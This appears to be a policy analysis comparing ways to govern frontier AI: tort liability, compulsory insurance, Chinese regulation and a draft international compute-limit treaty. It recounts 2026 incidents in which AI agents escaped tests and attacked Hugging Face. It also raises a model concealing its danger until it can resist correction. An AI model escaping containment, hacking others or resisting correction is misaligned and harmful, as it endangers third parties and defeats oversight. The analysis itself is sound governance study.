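| Question | Warner's bills | Kill switch bills | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover work before release? | For 21 days (July) or reportedly 45 (September), and only if release is planned | Yes, if the switch also covers internal systems | Yes, through periodic evaluations | Yes, including use in AI research |
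| Does the government learn of trouble in time? | Voluntary reports in July, reportedly 72 hours or 30 days in September | Not from the switch itself | Within 72 hours of an assessment that finds imminent risk, and through incident reports | Yes, if embedded evaluators must report to it |
| Does it say how much risk is too much? | No, capability only triggers a review | "Catastrophic harm" in the House bill, with no probability | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | No, but the wait applies at any level of risk |
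| Can someone stop the work? | Not under the July bill | Homeland Security, under the House bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The wait delays use in research, and other powers are undecided |
| Does a breach cost more than it gains? | Rarely, if the July bill's minimum fine of $100,000 a day applies | It depends on the penalty for ignoring an order | Probably, for a developer that defies a court | It depends on penalties Congress would have to set |

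A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $100,000 in about a minute. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill, which would have put the Department of Energy in charge of compulsory testing, set a minimum fine of $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The same developer earns that in about ten minutes. A month off the market would cost it more than $4 billion, an amount that a $100,000 daily fine would take 114 years to reach.

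## Proposals to make developers pay for harm

A law can make developers liable for harm, meaning they must pay for the harm they cause, instead of restricting in advance what they may do. A company that expects to pay for harm should take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, and should delay a model if no precaution is good enough.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants liability to be the centre of AI governance. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he argued that liability has a great advantage over rules because it does not require the government to know how to make a model safe. Developers know more about this than officials do, and liability would give them a reason to use that knowledge.

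### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is the usual standard for accidents in American law. A victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, explains that the victim must identify a reasonable precaution, other than not building the model, that would have prevented the injury.

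Hugging Face could probably meet this test, because OpenAI had monitoring software that it did not use on the agents behind the attack. But Hugging Face knows this only because OpenAI published it. If an agent escaped while the monitoring was on, the next victim would have to identify another precaution the company should have taken, and most of the evidence would be inside the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026) overstates the difficulty when it calls this "an impossible burden", because a claimant can obtain internal documents through a lawsuit, though the claimant would need experts to interpret them.

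Under strict liability, a victim only has to show that the developer's activity caused the harm. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. They must pay for injuries even if they were careful, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. If courts treated frontier AI the same way, Hugging Face would only need to prove that OpenAI's agents did the damage, which OpenAI has admitted. A judge could make this change without new legislation. But the existing doctrine covers activities with a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm", so it may not help a company whose only loss is stolen data.

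The choice of standard also affects how careful companies are. Courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of an industry does, so a developer that is no worse than its rivals may owe nothing, even if the whole industry is reckless. Under strict liability, it would pay for the harm it caused anyway, so it would gain by inventing a better precaution or running fewer dangerous experiments.

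### When the harm is more than a company can pay

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. If its developer can pay at most $500 billion, it expects to pay only $5 billion, even under perfect strict liability. The developer would therefore refuse to spend $7 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, even though it would be worth $10 billion to society. If the disaster were human extinction, nobody would be left to sue and the developer would pay nothing.

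The $500 billion figure is generous, because much of a frontier developer's value comes from the sales investors expect it to make. Those expected sales would shrink after a disaster, so victims might collect far less.

Insurance would not fill the gap. Weil told Filan that policies tend to be capped at around $10 billion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that even a company with several large policies can get at most about $20 billion of cover. Trout also estimates that all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, so the disaster in the example would use up nearly all of it.

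### Charging for disasters that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, which are payments on top of a victim's actual loss, when a model causes a modest accident that could have gone much worse. These damages would equal the expected cost of the disasters that the developer risked but could never have paid for.

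Weil gave Filan the example of a model that has a 0.01% chance of causing a million deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If a life is worth $10 million, a figure Filan mentioned, the expected cost is $1 billion for the first risk and $80 billion for the second, counting only the eight billion people now alive. A developer that expected to pay $81 billion would think hard before going ahead, since that is more than Anthropic's sales would total in a year at its third-quarter rate.

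Nearly all of that sum comes from the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure. If the jury believed one in ten million instead, the bill would fall to $9 billion. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, as in other trials, to argue about what risk the developer should have foreseen when it trained or released the model. The way the model failed would be part of the evidence. He thinks juries' mistakes would do little harm as long as they were not biased in one direction, because developers plan around the average award.

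This defence is weaker for very large awards. If one jury awarded $160 billion against a company with $500 billion and another awarded nothing, the company would pay $80 billion on average, as it should. But if the first jury awarded $1.6 trillion, the company would pay an average of $250 billion instead of $800 billion, because it cannot pay more than it has. Overestimates beyond that limit cannot balance the underestimates.

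American law would also have to change. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. A legislature could fix both problems, but it could not remove the constitutional limits on the size of awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. If a hacked company proved a loss of $20 million, that guideline would allow up to about $180 million, a tiny fraction of $81 billion.

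The scheme depends most of all on a smaller accident happening first. If the chance of one were 10%, the award would have to be $810 billion for the developer to expect to pay $81 billion. A company with $500 billion could not pay that, and could be made to pay the full charge only if the chance of a smaller accident were at least 16%. In a comment on his summary, Weil concedes that his framework would not work very well if developers expected smaller accidents to be rare.

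The incidents of 2026 suggest that problem is less serious for some kinds of danger. Agents escaped from tests dozens of times before any of them caused a catastrophe, and a court could have treated the attack on Hugging Face as a warning of something worse. But a model that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction would give no such warning.

Weil also recognises that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. He would therefore award punitive damages only to the extent that the best way to prevent the small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. Bad legal advice from a chatbot would lead to little or nothing in punitive damages. Companies could also respond by hiding accidents. OpenAI published long reports on its agents' behaviour, but it might not have done so if each report could have supported a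 claim for billions of dollars. A liability law of this kind would also need a strict duty to report incidents.

### When insurance makes companies safer

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not train a model until an insurer agreed to cover it. This would work much like a licence, except that the decision would be made by an insurer with its own money at risk. The requirement would also take effect before any accident, so it would restrain executives who did not believe the danger was real.

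But insurance can make people less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that insurance improves safety only when the insurer does more to prevent accidents than moral hazard does to cause them. An insurer can inspect its customers, charge risky ones more, refuse to cover them, or make cover depend on specific precautions. Trout finds that insurers do this best under certain conditions:

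- The insurer specialises in one industry, and ideally its customers own it, an arrangement called a mutual.
- It has few competitors, since a rival could win over customers after the first insurer had paid to make them safer.
- Liability is strict. Under negligence, an insurer that covers a whole industry can save money by keeping the industry's standards low.

Using figures from mid-2025, Trout concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion claim, an amount chosen because it is about the most that insurers could cover. Trout had expected the main problem to be that AI developers couldn't pay. Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026. So the largest developers can now pay for almost any ordinary accident. This does not contradict Weil, who is concerned with disasters many times larger. The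 loss in the example above is 50 times the claim Trout considered.

For the catastrophes that insurers could cover, Trout thinks other factors distort developers' decisions more. Developers are racing for a market that investors expect to be enormous. Safety research is expensive and helps rivals, so each company does too little of it. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, but each considers only the harm to itself. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That guess is consistent with Gan's finding that racing labs resist delay mainly because they are competing for the prize.

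The effect of an insurance law therefore depends heavily on its design. Trout expects little from a broad law that requires about $100 million of cover, lets insurers exclude catastrophes, and lets large companies insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout recommends a narrow law that would require each of the few developers at the frontier to have at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes from a financially strong outside insurer.

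Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the maximum payout. The market would probably fail above about $500 million. The government would then have to press developers to form a mutual insurer, or force insurers to share the risk in a pool.

At a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, roughly what Anthropic took in each day in the third quarter of 2026. That price would hardly slow a race between developers, so any benefit would have to come from the insurer's conditions, such as monitoring every test. But the insurer would lose the same $2 billion in a $1 trillion accident as in a $2 billion one, so it would have no financial reason to limit damage beyond $2 billion.

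Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government could cover the disasters that private insurers cannot, and charge developers according to the risk. For extinction, this charge would in effect be a tax. It would solve the problem of missing warnings, because developers would pay before anything went wrong. But officials would have to estimate the risk to set the price.

### What nuclear power shows

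No single insurer would cover the first American nuclear power plants. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress made operators of large plants buy all the private insurance available, which was then $60 million, and promised up to $500 million of public money for damage beyond that. It capped liability at the sum of the two. Operators now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion.

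This arrangement seems to have encouraged safety. According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the private cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its prices partly on what it finds. The shared second layer also gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to help pay for each other's accidents, they would have a similar reason to press each other to be careful.

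The sums are still small compared with the cost of a major disaster. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at nearly $190 billion, about 12 times the American total. Nuclear insurers also work alongside a regulator that licenses every plant and can shut it down, so their record is poor evidence that insurance could replace licensing.

### Where the law stands

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Victims would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

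A revised Product Liability Directive is still in place, and EU countries must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so developers must pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were careful. But only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not. The directive also does not cover a model that its developer never puts on the market.

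American law is less settled. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) says that courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product, and that developers use this to argue that state product liability laws do not apply to them. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would settle the question by letting individuals, states and the US attorney general sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a business that uses a model could have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

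The agent attacks of 2026 prompted further proposals. In September, Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley introduced the bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy and that it includes criminal liability for hacking. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, which is harder to prove than negligence. OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June that agents were moving through the company's network and let the test go on, but many accidents will leave no record of what the developer knew.

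Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee that developers could already be held to account under existing state law, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). OpenAI said it wanted to work with Hawley on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not endorse his bill. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

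OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would instead protect developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the protection would apply only if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A developer whose ordinary carelessness killed 50 people could still have to pay, while one whose carelessness killed 200 might not. The bill would therefore remove the incentive to take care where the harm is greatest, which is the reverse of what Weil wants. It would also reward companies for publishing their safety plans, which California already requires of large developers without offering them protection in return.

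Courts have not yet decided how these rules apply to an escaped agent. The early cases mostly concern people harmed by chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product liability claims against Character.AI over the suicide of her son, who had used its chatbot. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) discusses *St. Clair v. xAI*, a lawsuit over deepfake images. California's case against OpenAI is more relevant to the dangers of internal testing, but it relies on nuisance and consumer protection law.

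### Whether liability can take the place of regulation

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to three scholars who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. The scholars have the better argument about the largest dangers, because courts can make a company pay for the risk of extinction only if a smaller accident happens first. But regulators will miss some risks, and a developer that must pay for harm has a reason to look for them. Weil is right that any federal safety law should state that it does not displace liability claims, because otherwise a developer could comply with a weak rule and owe its victims nothing.

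| Question | Strict liability with wider punitive damages | Compulsory insurance for catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover work before release? | Yes, if the law treats training and testing as dangerous activities | Yes, if a developer needs cover before training |
| Does the government learn of trouble in time? | No, lawsuits come after the harm | Only if insurers must report what they find |
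| Does it say how much risk is too much? | No, it puts a price on risk | The insurer decides what it will cover |
| Can someone stop the work? | Not through damages alone | The insurer can, by refusing cover |
| Does a breach cost more than it gains? | Often for harm a company can pay for, but not for extinction without an earlier accident | It depends on the penalty for working without cover |

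## Proposals for an international limit

American courts can make OpenAI pay for harm, and Congress could require it to slow down, but neither has power over a developer in Beijing. If one country slows its companies down, a rival state or a company elsewhere can continue. This concern is the most common argument against slowing down. It has also led some researchers to propose a treaty that would stop the most advanced AI development everywhere at once.

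### How strong the argument from China is

The argument depends first on how far China is behind the United States. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They base this on a comparison of released models from 2025, so it may not hold for unreleased models.

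If every American developer delayed once for six weeks, as Anthropic did, the United States would lose about a quarter of a six-month lead. The 51 extra months that Gan's model recommends are more than eight times as long as that lead. Rivalry with China is therefore a weak objection to short delays, as it is to audits and incident reports.

The value of a lead in AI depends on the danger. Coming second is bad if the main worry is that a hostile state will use AI as a weapon. But if it is loss of control, winning the race protects nobody, because the first country to build a superintelligence endangers everyone, including itself.

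Governments also have more to lose than companies. In the two-firm illustration, a firm that would lose more than 15 times the value of the prize is careful whatever its rival does. Few companies own that much, but a government could lose its whole country. If the leaders of both states believed the danger was real, they would have better reasons to hold back than OpenAI and Anthropic have. If they were less sure, each state would hold back only if it expected the other to, and would want some way to check.

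A joint halt would also last longer before anyone else caught up. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest country would need a couple of years.

### What China requires of its own developers

Chinese developers already work under rules that the United States lacks. Interim measures on generative AI from 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) treats China's system as a ready-made checkpoint for dangerous models. A 2024 technical standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to test questions to be acceptable.

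That number measures what a model says to its users, not whether people can control it. The interim measures and an earlier set of rules on synthetic media deal mainly with harmful content. 兰 (2024), a reporter for the state news agency Xinhua, called for stronger law against face-swapping fraud, pornography and mass-produced rumours. The interim measures exempt research that does not provide a service to the public, so if a Chinese company had been testing the model that attacked Hugging Face, it would probably not have needed approval.

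China has since added several layers:

- Since November 2025, companies that run networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. California allows 15 days for most AI incidents.
- An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added general provisions on AI safety, which Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) described before lawmakers passed it.
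- By July 2026 the authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, gives data leaks and false answers as examples of what it addresses.
- By August China had written nearly 200 key AI standards and was organising ethics reviews in several cities, according to 闫 (2026), in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*.

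On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, from development to use. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), reports that developers will have to strengthen their risk management and disclose dangers, incidents and security flaws. Companies will get transition periods and "sandboxes", where they can try out products under lighter rules.

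The announcement included no date or draft text, so it is unclear whether the law will cover models that a company uses only internally. If it does, China will regulate frontier research more closely than the United States does. Wang also promised to keep encouraging open AI development, and no later law can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Outsiders know little about how carefully Chinese companies test for the largest dangers. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis found that the developers had published safety results for only 31 of the models, and had done so by launch for nine of those. The companies may have tested more models privately or shown results to officials.

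Chinese officials can already keep a chatbot from the public, so it is wrong to say that China would never restrain its developers. But nobody has yet seen officials there hold back a Chinese company's research because of a risk of losing control of AI.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They drafted a fifteen-article treaty to stop anyone from building a superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. They think that could take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council, which could admit other members. The council would act only by consensus, and a technical body under it would do the daily work.

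The main limits apply to training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
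| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that used three times the compute limit. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous and developers keep getting more out of the same compute.

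Governments would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Each country would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days and update it every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

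The draft provides for a series of responses to a suspected breach:

1. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. The council can order an inspection, and the country must open the site within 24 hours.
3. If the council finds a breach, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, any member may sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment. It must state publicly what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

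A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its AI chips or destroy them.

### How inspectors might find or miss a secret training run

A member state that wanted to break the limit in secret with 1,000 H100s would first need chips that are missing from the register. Sales records would reveal most of them, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A state could also have hidden some before it signed.

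It then needs a building with electricity. A thousand of these chips draw about 0.7 megawatts, little enough power to hide in an ordinary factory. It also needs engineers and technicians, any of whom could report it to a foreign government. The treaty would offer informants and their families asylum.

The state could exceed the limit after only 12 days of training. The table uses the draft's assumption that each chip does about a thousand trillion useful operations a second. The last column gives the evidence that, according to the draft, is most useful to foreign governments.

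| Hidden H100s | Power for the chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | 12 days | Satellites, power use, sales records, informants |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | 4 months | The same |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | 3 years | Sales records and informants, with some help from satellites |
| 100 | 0.07 MW | 4 months | 32 years | Sales records and informants |
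| 16 | 0.01 MW | 2 years | 198 years | The same |

A training run large enough to match today's frontier models would be much easier to detect than one just above the treaty's limit. Anyone trying to use 10^26 FLOP within a few months would need a site that satellites could probably see. Because the limit is low, a smaller run that inspectors miss could exceed it and still fall short of the frontier.

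A state could also cheat inside a declared data centre by presenting training as ordinary use of an existing model. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than ordinary use does, so inspectors could restrict the connections between them. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check that it gave the same result. A third way to cheat is to spread a training run over 63 sites with 16 chips each. This would be a breach, because the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, but no single site would look unusual. Slow connections between the sites would make the run take longer, and the draft bans research that would make training across sites practical.

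The United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory, even if a violation were suspected, because the council decides by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft takes as its model, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it, though no country has ever requested one. The draft relies on each power's intelligence services where inspections are blocked, but an intelligence report would be a weak basis for sanctions, let alone an air strike.

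China may also refuse the routine checks. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argued before the autumn 2026 talks that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. The draft would let the technical body demand copies of a model during training. To protect confidential information, it would bar inspectors from taking data away and allow lighter checks at military sites, but lighter checks are easier to cheat.

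### When training needs less compute

A limit on compute weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after three years a developer would need about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that once took 10^26. A thousand hidden chips could do that training in 43 days instead of three years. After five years, the same ability would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ban's threshold.

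The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, which it calls regrettable but necessary. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. American law already makes some nuclear research secret from the moment somebody does it. But a person can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, which satellites cannot detect. The ban would probably slow progress, but not stop it, by ending most funding and publication.

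AI models that do research themselves are a harder problem. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough for ordinary use to bring superintelligence much closer. By August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Inspectors would now have to know what every large group of running models was working on, as well as whether anyone was training a new model. The draft warns that such monitoring could become impossible if AI kept advancing. A treaty written today would need to limit how people use existing models, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

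### Power, force and lost benefits

A system for tracking computers and interviewing researchers could help a government suppress its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that succeeded in controlling a superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent. Narrow legal powers and public reports would help prevent abuse in democracies, but much less in China.

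The treaty's threat of force is also uneven. The proposal cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent, but nobody could safely bomb a data centre in China or the United States, because both have nuclear weapons. If either country cheated, the real penalty would be that the other started racing again.

The last objection is that a halt would delay useful AI, such as systems that find new medicines. The dispute depends on how many deaths AI could prevent and how much a halt would lower the chance of extinction, as an example with invented numbers shows. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would result in 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the halt would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the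 chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the halt would need to lower that chance by more than 3.75 points.

Scher and colleagues assume a risk of about 10%, so they would accept either loss. Somebody who put the risk at 1% might accept neither, because a halt would have to remove three-quarters of the danger to justify even the smaller one. The draft reduces the loss by allowing specialised medical AI and the continued use of existing models. A shorter halt would also reduce it, and Scher and colleagues concede that five years might lower the risk substantially, but doubt it would be enough.

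### What people have asked for and what governments have agreed

The draft describes one way to carry out the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. When the Center for AI Safety described the statement, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. One signatory stresses in Asia Times that the proposal is a ban, not the temporary pause that an open letter requested in 2023.

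The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, as a licensing law would. It is short enough for people with very different politics to sign. But it does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how close to superintelligence a company could get. The range of signatories is evidence of public concern, though it does not show that they agree on chip inspections or air strikes.

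The United States and China have agreed to much less. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts that both governments published after President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The two countries made two commitments: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet again by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue only because Trump prefers that name for AI in general.

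The leaders' statements went further and did not always agree. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

Trump had changed his tone by 19 November, when the two leaders met in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), notes that Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved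 in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. Just before the summit, the United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

The incident channel could still prevent a war. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power grid, the US government could explain that it was an accident before the Chinese government mistook it for an attack. But it could do so only if it knew about the escape. OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face for a week, and no federal law requires a developer to report such an event. The channel would work better if both countries had strict rules requiring their developers to report incidents.

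Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path to their treaty, and the steps taken in 2026 resemble its beginning. Next, each country would confidentially disclose its most dangerous systems to the other and announce large training runs in advance. Neither step requires foreign inspectors, so governments could try them without settling the disputes over a ban. Chatham House expects lasting international rules to emerge only after a crisis, if at all. The 2026 incidents may have been a mild crisis of this kind, since the two governments began talking within weeks. The timing does not prove that the incidents prompted the talks.

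| Question | China's rules in force | Draft treaty | US–Chinese texts of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover work before release? | Mostly not, since the main measures exempt research that does not serve the public | Yes, from before training | No |
| Does the government learn of trouble in time? | Within four hours for serious cybersecurity incidents, but perhaps not for an escape that does no damage | Often for large sites, less reliably for small ones | Only if a developer tells its own government |
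| Does it say how much risk is too much? | It sets a pass mark for a model's answers, but not for loss of control | It limits compute instead | No |
| Can someone stop the work? | Officials can block or suspend a public service | Inspectors can refuse a training run, and members can use force | No |
| Does a breach cost more than it gains? | Probably for a public service that officials shut down | Probably for a small state, but not clearly for the United States or China | No penalty |
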